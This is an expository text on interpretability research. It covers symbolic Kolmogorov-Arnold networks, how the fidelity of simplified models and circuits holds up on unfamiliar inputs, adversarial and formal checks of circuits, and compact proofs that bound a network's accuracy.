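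Compression doesn't always have this effect. On the Ikeda map, a chaotic system from optics, S2KAN with β = 1 used 60% fewer parameters than the KAN and had less than a quarter of its one-step error. It usually stayed chaotic, though one of its ten runs settled into the wrong long-term behaviour. The right penalty depends on the system.

S2KAN can also be inaccurate on a formula that an ordinary KAN approximates well. On ten standard test formulas with three network shapes each, the typical error of ordinary KANs was within 1% of the target's standard deviation in 29 of 30 cases, and that of S2KANs in 23. For sin(*x*²) cos(*x*) − 1, S2KANs of one shape had a median R² of 0.80 and a symbolic fidelity of 100% with two building blocks at the stricter tolerance. The ordinary KANs had an R² of 1.0000 but a symbolic fidelity of only 13%.

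### Symbolic-KANs and the readability of the whole

*Symbolic—KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026) goes further by removing the splines. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies one function from a list, such as sin *x* or *x*². Training begins with a mixture of functions in every unit and gradually concentrates the weight on one. The program then deletes the others and tunes the remaining constants. The final network is already a formula and needs no conversion, but it cannot use a spline where no function on the list fits well.

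On data from *x*², this method kept two units, which computed *x* and then *x*². The results were much harder to read when the network had to solve a differential equation whose solution is sin³(6*x*). The network used 24 functions in four layers, although two units in a single layer could express the solution as (3 sin 6*x* − sin 18*x*)/4. Its error was 0.9% on inputs from −4 to 4, compared with more than 20% for two other kinds of network.

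The choice of functions also changed with the range. For inputs from −2 to 2, the first layer used a cosine, two exponentials and three squares. From −4 to 4, it used three sines, a cosine and two copies of *x*. Faroughi and colleagues see the larger share of sines and cosines as evidence that the method finds the right kind of function. However, someone who read only the network for the narrower range could easily get the wrong idea of the solution. The researchers had switched off the pruning of whole units in this experiment, so a smaller network may have been possible.

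Faroughi and colleagues acknowledge that a deep KAN written out as a formula can be as opaque as an ordinary network. The formula grows quickly with depth, because each hidden node's formula is repeated wherever a later edge uses that node. The Ikeda networks have the shape [2, 4, 4, 4, 2] and 48 edges. Written out in full, the formula for one output contains up to 212 edge functions, each of which may have several terms. S2KAN's median symbolic fidelity on this system was 100% at the looser tolerance with three building blocks. Keeping the edges separate shortens the description, but the reader still has to work out what they compute together. Bagrow and Bongard leave open the question of when interpretable components produce an interpretable model.

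### Comparisons with ordinary networks

A KAN is a reasonable alternative to an ordinary network, or MLP, only if it predicts about as well. Liu and colleagues reported favourable results. For example, a KAN with about 200 parameters predicted a property of mathematical knots with 81.6% accuracy, compared with 78% for an earlier DeepMind MLP with about 300,000 parameters. Later comparisons by other researchers have had mixed results.

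Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, compared KANs with MLPs on 12 tabular datasets. KANs were more accurate on nine, and across all 12 they were more accurate by an average of 1.8 percentage points. But on most datasets the KANs had about 16 times as many parameters as the MLPs. KANs took between 30 seconds and two hours to train, while no MLP took more than about three seconds. The researchers used default settings throughout, so the study doesn't show whether KANs would beat larger or better-tuned MLPs.

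Comparisons at equal size favour MLPs on most kinds of data. *Bridging KAN and MLP* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Yu, Yu and Wang that matched the two kinds of network by parameter count or computation. MLPs did better on tables, images, text and audio, while KANs did better at fitting symbolic formulas. Fan and colleagues also found that MLPs with a similar number of parameters performed strongly on all three real-world datasets they used. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, although the KAN was much smaller and faster to train.

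Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers train the MLPs. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (November 2026) used both kinds of network to find the lowest-energy form of a skyrmion, a stable twist in a physical field. The KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an MLP with default settings, but the energies differed by less than 0.0001 when the MLP had a different activation function and a tuned learning rate. Whether the KAN or the tuned MLP did better depended on whether the researchers gave both the same number of passes through the data or the same amount of time.

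## Simplified models on inputs they were not fitted to

A simplified model can match the original on the inputs used to derive it but differ elsewhere, as the formulas for the sine did outside the recorded range. Researchers fit and test a simplified model on inputs from some distribution *P*, such as ordinary web text, but a checker often wants to know about inputs from another distribution *Q*, such as prompts from people trying to misuse the model.

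Good fidelity on *P* limits the error on *Q* only if *P* covers *Q*. If no input is more than *k* times as likely under *Q* as under *P*, then

average error on *Q* ≤ *k* × average error on *P*

Suppose a simplified model disagrees with the original on 1% of inputs from *P*, the distribution it was fitted to, and no input is more than *k* times as likely under *Q* as under *P*. If *k* is 5, the models disagree on at most 5% of inputs from *Q*. If *k* is 100 or more, the limit is at least 100% and so doesn't constrain the disagreement. If *Q* contains inputs that never occur under *P*, as is often the case when its inputs are longer or more deeply nested, no such *k* exists.

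### Bracket languages

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how fidelity changes on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They tested the networks on predicting the type of a closing bracket whose partner was at least 10 positions back, which requires finding the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The first attention layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second seemed to find the most recent earlier position at the same depth.

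The researchers simplified only the second attention layer, in three ways:

- **Singular value decomposition (SVD).** They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and kept only the few directions in which these vectors were largest. The method is closely related to PCA.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the same keys and queries into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of its nearest group.
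- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the single highest-scoring token. This method uses no data.

A simplified model that kept only four of the 32 dimensions agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. It often disagreed with the original on new patterns, where the original was still almost always right. The original was right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified model with eight dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original mostly succeeded.

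The version with one-hot attention had the opposite fault. It matched the original closely except on more deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied only that version would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

The contrast between familiar and new patterns overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, though. The strings with familiar patterns were at most 30 tokens long, because long patterns rarely repeat. Even with one bracket type, 16 pairs of brackets can be balanced in about 35 million ways. When Friedman and colleagues drew more strings from the training distribution, almost all had new patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new patterns. The simplified models were therefore already unfaithful on typical inputs, and the test on familiar patterns was too easy to reveal this problem. Only the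 deeper strings were outside the training distribution.

### Errors in either direction

Discarding information usually makes a simplified model less capable than the original. The reduced keys and queries preserved whether a depth was odd or even, but made the exact depth less precise. Suppose a simplified model looks for the most recent opening bracket at any odd depth when it should look for one at depth 1. This makes no difference in strings nested at most two deep, because 1 is the only odd depth. After `([{}]`, however, the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is `{`, at depth 3, so the model predicts `}` instead of the correct `)`.

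A simplification can also make a model more capable by discarding noise. Suppose the original model gives 40% of its attention to the correct round bracket and 20% to each of three square brackets. It may predict a square bracket, because the square brackets get 60% of the attention in total. One-hot attention, which keeps only the bracket with the most attention, picks the round one. It gained most in cases like this, where the original already gave the correct bracket the most attention.

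A simplified model can be more or less accurate than the original network on inputs it was not fitted to. Cranmer and colleagues' formula for dark matter was more accurate on the densest halos than the network it was derived from, while the most compressed Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) failed to reproduce an ecosystem's chaotic behaviour. Someone checking the original therefore can't treat the simplified model's performance as a lower or upper limit on the original's.

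### Code in unfamiliar languages

Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. They applied SVD to one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it did not discernibly fall on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. They suggest that real code, unlike the artificial bracket strings, contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

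Agreement fell slightly in new languages for spaces and keywords, and more for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. In one head that helps copy such names, cutting the keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated words to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. A test on Java alone would have shown that this head was hard to simplify, but would have missed the larger drop in the other languages.

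A change of inputs doesn't always reduce fidelity. In another task, transformers turned instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. Simplifying their attention heads caused no extra disagreement with the original models on instructions that combined other words with a verb the basic training data had shown only on its own. It caused a little extra disagreement on longer sequences.

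### Possible causes

A simplification fitted to one kind of text may lack directions needed to represent another. For example, if activations on familiar text lie along a horizontal line and those on new text along a line tilted by 30 degrees, a dictionary with only the horizontal direction loses a quarter of the new activations' squared length (sin² 30° = 0.25). Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. To test a remedy, they applied autoencoders and transcoders to kinds of text not used in training, then refitted the dictionary entries to about 2,000 activations from the new text. They did not change the rule for which features are active.

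The table shows how much the language model's loss changed when the reconstruction replaced the real activations.

| Model | New text | Original dictionary | Refitted dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, transcoder | financial filings | 0.0201 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2 small, transcoder | prompts that invite false answers | 0.0473 | 0.0014 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | financial filings | 0.0300 | 0.0230 |
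| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | prompts that invite false answers | 0.0354 | 0.0276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, autoencoder | prompts that invite false answers | 0.0652 | 0.0602 |

Refitting removed nearly all of the error in GPT-2, but less than a quarter in Pythia and only 8% in Llama. The fitting data are clearly one cause of the error, but these figures alone don't show how much they contribute, since refitting might also have reduced the error on familiar text. When Lim and colleagues only rotated GPT-2's dictionary towards the new text's main directions, the mismatch in directions disappeared, but switching off the most important features had much less effect on the model's output than before (0.44 against 0.74). The dictionary had therefore become less useful for identifying what the model uses.

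The fitting data also can't explain the failures on new bracket patterns, because Friedman and colleagues took their 1,000 strings from the same distribution. A more likely explanation is that some features matter a great deal but vary little. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about its input, one easy and one hard. It answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the answer to the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variance and the answer to the hard one for about 5%. A method that keeps the directions with the most variance will preserve the answer to the easy question and may lose the answer to the hard one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments,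 points out that autoencoders have the same bias because they minimize squared error.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn easy features first. Training on the hard question first reduced the imbalance. Another part arises because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways at once, which spreads the feature over many directions that each vary only slightly.

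Some tasks may also tolerate less error than others. To copy a name, a network has to attend to a particular earlier token, and a small error in the keys can make it attend to the wrong one. The same error does little harm when the network predicts a space, because it has many clues to where spaces belong. The differences between kinds of character in the code experiment fit this explanation, but it remains a conjecture because Friedman and colleagues did not vary the required precision separately from difficulty or frequency.

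### Force laws from an orbit predictor

Symbolic regression can give a different formula for every sample of inputs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on new systems. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the sun's pull on each planet. For each of five random samples of solar systems, they used the symbolic regression program PySR to find a formula for these predictions in terms of the two masses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the distance *r*.

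| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp *m*₂)) |

When the researchers gave a second model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law in every sample. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample.

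The formulas are weak evidence for that conclusion. Formulas 2, 3 and 5 leave out distance and vary by less than a factor of two whatever the masses are, whereas the true force falls by a factor of 100 when the distance grows tenfold. Formula 4 can give negative values, which are impossible for the strength of a force. The transformer receives a whole history of positions, but the search could use only three variables. If the predictions depend on anything else, no formula in those variables will fit well, and the search will return whichever one happens to fit the sample slightly better than the others, so the result will reflect the sample and the search more than the network.

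Formulas fitted to different samples can differ even when each is exact and the component follows a single rule. If a component computes |*x*|, a search over positive inputs returns *x* and a search over negative inputs returns −*x*. Each formula is perfect on its own sample, and a single formula covers both if the search allows absolute values. To distinguish a formula that holds on only some inputs from one that fits poorly everywhere, a checker can compare its error with that of a constant, both on its own sample and on the others. A formula that barely beats a constant on its own sample describes almost nothing. One that is very accurate there but fails elsewhere describes part of the network's behaviour, and the next step is to find the inputs on which it stops holding.

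The formulas also describe the transformer after the extra training on forces, not the original orbit predictor. Vafa and colleagues got better evidence about the orbit predictor from a test that doesn't use formulas. They trained copies of it on 100 small datasets in which the answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

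A network may also follow a compact rule that uses other variables. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on simpler simulations of a single planet and varied how many past positions they received. They tested how well a linear formula could recover physical quantities from the internal activations. With 100 past positions, the formula recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it recovered the force better (0.999) than the shape (about 0.9). The networks with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately.

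A network given a long history of positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler did, without calculating any force. Someone might find nonsense when searching such a network for a law of gravity, but a good formula when searching it for the geometry of an ellipse. Vafa and colleagues trained different networks, and a quantity that can be read from a network isn't necessarily one that the network uses. But the result shows that a failed search may reflect the choice of variables more than the network itself.

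### Circuits in larger language models

The same problem affects circuits in models with billions of parameters. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied four standard tasks in wording, complexity or subject matter and found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the circuits on other variants of the same task. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. A transfer counted as a failure if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the sampling noise, so some of these failures may be small.

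Others were large. One task gives the model a list of which object is in which box, followed by a question about one of the boxes. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, where 1 matches the full model, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Faithfulness and the share of connections that two circuits had in common both fell steadily as the objects' positions moved further apart. On the task of continuing a repeated sequence, however, every circuit transferred.

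Searching with more kinds of prompt produces a circuit that works more widely but may combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed the box task with addition and searched for a single circuit in Llama. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuits found for each task separately (0.92 and 0.60). Those separate circuits failed on each other's task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. Almost all of the mixed circuit's connections (98%) were also in at least one of the separate circuits. High faithfulness on a broad set of prompts is therefore no evidence that the model handles them all in the same way.

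Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also find that rephrased prompts tend to activate different circuits. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be hard to find because the task can be phrased in countless ways. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits that distinguish living from non-living things worked well in some settings where only the data or only the kind of answer changed, but failed in another.

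### Changing the inputs deliberately

The most direct check is to compare the simplified model with the original on inputs that differ from the fitting data in a planned way, such as longer strings, other languages or rephrased questions. The shift should match what the checker wants to know. One-hot attention passed every test that Friedman and colleagues ran on bracket strings except the one with deeper nesting, so success on one shift is weak evidence of success on another. Checkers can find some useful shifts by asking which other rules would explain the same behaviour, as with the same-gender prompts on which pronoun circuits failed.

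Anyone checking a simplified model should also record the original model's accuracy on the new inputs. If both models fail there, the simplified model's low score doesn't show that it is unfaithful to the original. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports the full models' results for this reason.

New kinds of input are useful for choosing a simplification as well as testing it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Some features did this well across several domains, but the standard search method failed to find them. Anyone who uses one new domain to choose the features needs another for the final test.

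### Repeating the simplification

A second check is to derive the simplified model several times, with different random seeds and data samples. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits, and recommends that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are. Autoencoder features also vary with the seed, and *FaithfulSAE* (2025) suggests that this happens because the autoencoders are trained on text unfamiliar to the language model.

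Circuits with different parts may still behave alike. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits found on one draw of prompts performed at 99.0% to 101.7% of their original level on other draws. The study recommends at least five draws for models with a billion parameters or more. Anyone checking a circuit should therefore compare the outputs of the circuits from repeated runs as well as their parts.

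If two simplified models give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them must differ from the original network there, so these inputs are a good place to start looking for errors. Agreement doesn't prove that the models match the original network, because repeated searches can all return the same formula, and that formula can still fail outside the range of the recorded data.

### Searching for disagreement

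Researchers can also search for the inputs on which a simplified model differs most from the original. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does this for three published circuits in small language models. For each task, it pairs 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supply replacement activations, and calculates the KL divergence between model and circuit for all million pairs.

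| Circuit's task | Average KL | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two people receives an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a Python description | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

For the first task, the worst cases often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, so parts of the model outside the circuit may respond to these. For the second, seven of the ten worst cases took their replacement activations from the same prompt, which had a parameter called `file`. The circuit then tended to predict `file` even though the prompt it was completing had no such parameter. The third circuit's most likely answer was the same as the model's even in its ten worst cases.

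The averages were already poor for the first two circuits. If a model is certain of a token, a divergence of 5.15 means the circuit gives that token a probability of only 0.6%. The replacement rule partly explains these averages. In the original datasets for the first task, the prompts in each pair differed only in the names, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the objects and places differ.

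They also calculate that such a search needs 1,049 independent samples. With that many, the divergence that only 0.5% of the samples exceed is, with 95% confidence, at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This estimate does not cover the worst 1% of inputs, and the dataset for the first task contained just eight objects.

A terrible score on one input doesn't always mean the circuit is flawed. Wu and colleagues argue that extreme scores often result from how researchers define unfaithfulness. For example, a score that divides by the original model's effect on a prompt becomes huge when that effect is close to zero. KL divergence doesn't divide by this effect, but a single token can still dominate it. Researchers should look at the actual outputs, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did for the ten worst cases, before concluding that the circuit is flawed.

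For small networks, a verification program can cover every input in a continuous region, which sampling cannot do. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The program then tries to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a small neighbourhood of a given image. On four image tasks, only 9.5% to 46.5% of circuits chosen by testing on samples met this standard.

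When the researchers instead removed a component only if the program could prove that the match would hold, every circuit met the standard. On one set of photographs, these circuits averaged 19.2 filters instead of 16.5, and finding each one took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. The same method can test a circuit against a whole range of replacement activations. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed that test in 33% to 63% of cases. The guarantees cover only the chosen neighbourhoods, and current verification programs can't handle large language models.

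## Proving how much of a model's accuracy an interpretation accounts for

The verification programs described above prove that a circuit matches its network near one chosen input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim for a guarantee that covers every input. They turn an interpretation of a network into a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy. If the interpretation is good, the program can guarantee high accuracy with much less computation than testing every input.

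### From an interpretation to a guarantee

Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument, so far written on paper, that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong interpretation therefore produces a bound that is low but still valid. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs, and don't count the time people spend studying the network.

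It is possible to prove something about a network's accuracy without interpreting the network. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation, and running the network on every input gives the exact figure. Running a highly accurate network on half of the inputs guarantees an accuracy of at least about 50%. An interpretation is useful if it guarantees more than this with the same amount of computation.

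The program also has to allow for everything the interpretation leaves out. Gross and colleagues use worst-case ablation, which they call pessimal ablation, to give the unexplained parts whatever values would harm the network's performance most. Mean ablation would instead set those parts to their average. Suppose the explained part of a network puts the correct answer 5 points ahead of its closest rival, and two unexplained parts can each shift that lead by up to 3 points in either direction, with an average shift of zero. Under mean ablation, the lead is still 5 and the answer is right. Under worst-case ablation, the lead is 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, so the proof can't count this input as correct, even if the two parts never both lower the lead by 3 points at the same time.

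### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to check exhaustively. The models' average accuracy was 0.9992.

The researchers studied one network in detail and then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order or of which number comes last. Its attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in value, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it. For the input 44, 45, 10, 3, this would give 45 about 77% of the attention and 44 almost all of the rest. The head then copies what it attends to, which raises the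 score of 45 the most. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

### Brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs

The researchers built 102 proof strategies from this interpretation: a brute-force check, a "cubic" proof and 100 variants of a shorter "sub-cubic" proof. The table shows average results for five of these strategies.

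| Proof | What it simplifies | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | checks only inputs with up to three different numbers | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | also avoids checking every combination of three numbers | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | also reduces the attention scores to one pattern plus an error | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
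| Sub-cubic, cheapest attention bound | also avoids multiplying out the attention matrices | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The cubic proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. A mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than repeating the most harmful of them would. The network must therefore be right on 44, 45, 10, 3 if it is right on simpler inputs such as 44, 45, 44, 3 and 10, 45, 10, 3. The proof only has to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. It also assumes that the numbers come in the most harmful order, so it doesn't have to check each order separately. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values, compared with the fifth power for brute force.

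With 2²⁵ operations, a brute-force check could test only about four of the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof guarantees correct answers on 95.31% of the inputs with the same number of operations. But if the network fails on 44, 45, 44, 3, the proof can't count 44, 45, 10, 3 as correct, even when the network gets it right. On average, the proof leaves about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee, although the networks get only about 13,000 wrong.

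The sub-cubic proof makes two further simplifications. First, it groups all values well below the largest number and assumes that the head copies whichever of them does the most harm. This weakens the proven accuracy bound only slightly if the head gives those values almost no attention. Second, it treats copying separately from the direct path, through which the last number affects the output without passing through the head. For that path, the proof assumes the most harmful last number, whatever the largest number is.

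Adding up the worst case of each part of a network can give a bound that is far too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the correct answer's lead when the largest number is even and nothing when it is odd. Another part subtracts 8 points when the largest number is even and adds 2 when it is odd, and in both cases its effect varies by up to 1 point either way depending on the last number. The lead is never below 1, but the separate worst cases, 0 and −9, add up to −9 because the first occurs when the largest number is odd and the second when it is even. Moving the second part's average effect for each largest number into the first part fixes this. The combined minimum is then 2, the remaining variation subtracts at most 1, and the bound is 1, which is the true minimum. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.349 instead of 0.702, for about the same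 number of operations.

### Unexplained dimensions

Gross and colleagues count unexplained dimensions to measure how much of a network's behaviour an interpretation does not explain. These are the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the behaviour fully, if the structure the proof assumes were correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs a score for each of 64 answers on each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof divides the network into five tables, three with 64 × 64 entries and two with 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴.

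Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that a short proof requires understanding. But the number of unexplained dimensions doesn't measure how much of the network a person can now read. These networks have only 8,320 weights, fewer than the numbers in the cubic proof's tables, and even the proofs that explain the most leave about 4,000 dimensions unexplained, roughly half the number of weights. Gross and colleagues couldn't find a way to bound the copying step that took less computation than multiplying out its matrices. They attribute this partly to not understanding how the network copies so many numbers through a vector of only 32.

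The bounds also reflect how well an interpretation fits a particular network. Some proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number attended to. Networks whose scores were closer to this pattern got higher bounds from proofs of the same length. In the clearest case, this closeness explained 41% of the variation in the bounds.

### Why small errors compound

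A part of the network that hardly matters in practice can still lower the bound. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Position changes a number's score by about 0.3 on average, compared with 1.24 for increasing the number by one. On most inputs, the largest number's score exceeds the others by far more than the effect of position. But for the input 44, 44, 45, 44, the number 45 gets only 53% of the attention even without any effect from position. If position lowered its score by 0.3 and raised the others by 0.3, its share would fall to 39%, and the network would probably answer 44. Ablation measures the effect of position on the network's actual inputs, but a proof that doesn't track the order of the numbers has to allow for the worst order.

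The problem gets much worse when errors pass through several steps. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices together, and the product is very close to a single pattern, with the next-largest component only about 1/620 as large. A proof that takes less computation would approximate each matrix separately, without multiplying them out. It would then have to allow for the four small errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee useless.

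Suppose four error matrices are multiplied together, and every entry in them is 1 or −1. Each of the three multiplications adds up 32 products per entry. If the signs are random, the products mostly cancel, and the final entries have a typical size of about 181. If all the signs line up, the entries reach 32,768. When the signs are random, a proof that can't rule out the second case gives an error estimate about 181 times too high. Multiplying out the matrices would give the true error, but the short proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, so the same difficulty may arise between the layers of larger networks.

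### Longer lists and other tasks

The proofs scale well to longer inputs. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%, compared with an actual accuracy of about 99.5% estimated from samples. But these networks still had one layer and no MLP.

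Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to an MLP. Their networks add two numbers and output the remainder after dividing by 59. The neurons in the MLP act like the thin rectangles that approximate the area under a curve. For inputs *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, this area is

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

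where the integral runs from −π to π, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and *k* is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Because the error of such an approximation depends on how the rectangles are spaced, Yip and colleagues could limit it from the weights alone, without running the MLP on every pair of numbers. The bound is useful in the sense that the guaranteed error is smaller than the quantity being approximated, which is a modest standard.

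In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare rival interpretations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. For each network, their program builds an idealized version that follows the interpretation exactly. It then calculates how far ahead the correct answer is in the idealized version, and the most that lead could shrink in the real network. If some of the lead remains, the real network must also be right. The proof thus turns a limit on the worst-case error between the idealized and real networks into a guarantee about the real network's accuracy.

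The program took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and close to zero for about half. Many of the failures occurred because the networks lacked some of the structure that the interpretation described. An earlier interpretation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% in every case. Researchers had tested that interpretation by intervening on the networks and had found no evidence against it. But when Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the interpretation couldn't be right, the results looked similar.

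### Attempts to reach language models

One way to deal with compounding errors is to change the network. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross describes projects that finetune networks to suppress noise that serves no purpose, so that proofs no longer have to allow for it. A 2025 paper by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi list as forthcoming, is about finetuning networks to match their interpretation. A guarantee from this approach applies to the finetuned network, not the original.

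Another obstacle is that people have had to write a new proof for each kind of network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct one automatically, in principle, from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. The limit on the error grows from layer to layer:

error limit after a layer = *K* × error limit before it + new error

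where *K* is the most that the layer can amplify a difference in its input. If *K* is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit after ten layers is 102. If *K* were 1, it would be 1.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the features' total effect on a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. The resulting bounds are informative for single MLP layers, but not for a whole model.

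In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) certify fidelity instead of accuracy. For a given sentence, they construct a region that contains a layer's activations for many versions of the sentence with words replaced by synonyms. A verification program then computes an upper bound on the difference between the layer and its sparse replacement anywhere in that region. In GPT-2, this bound was larger in later layers. The differences the researchers found by searching for bad cases were also larger there, which means that the replacements really were less faithful in those layers.

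Retraining the autoencoder for one middle layer to lower this limit reduced it by about 90%. Even then, the verification program could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest when the wording changed. This instability may come partly from GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. The program can't yet handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff treat each layer separately.

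### Guarantees and estimates

A low bound can mean that an interpretation is wrong or that it is correct but incomplete. Wu and colleagues concede that the earlier interpretation they tested made true observations about individual neurons, although its bound was 0%. It didn't specify how the neurons work together, so the proof had to allow for the worst case. The researchers may also have made the proof more pessimistic than necessary, since there is no fixed procedure for turning an interpretation into a proof. A high bound from a short proof is therefore much stronger evidence for an interpretation than a low bound is against it.

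The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the original study, doubts that guarantees will ever work for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it argues that a proof must account for every way parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that no hidden pattern exists is often extremely hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to doubt it. Gross is more optimistic, and told Filan that he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs.

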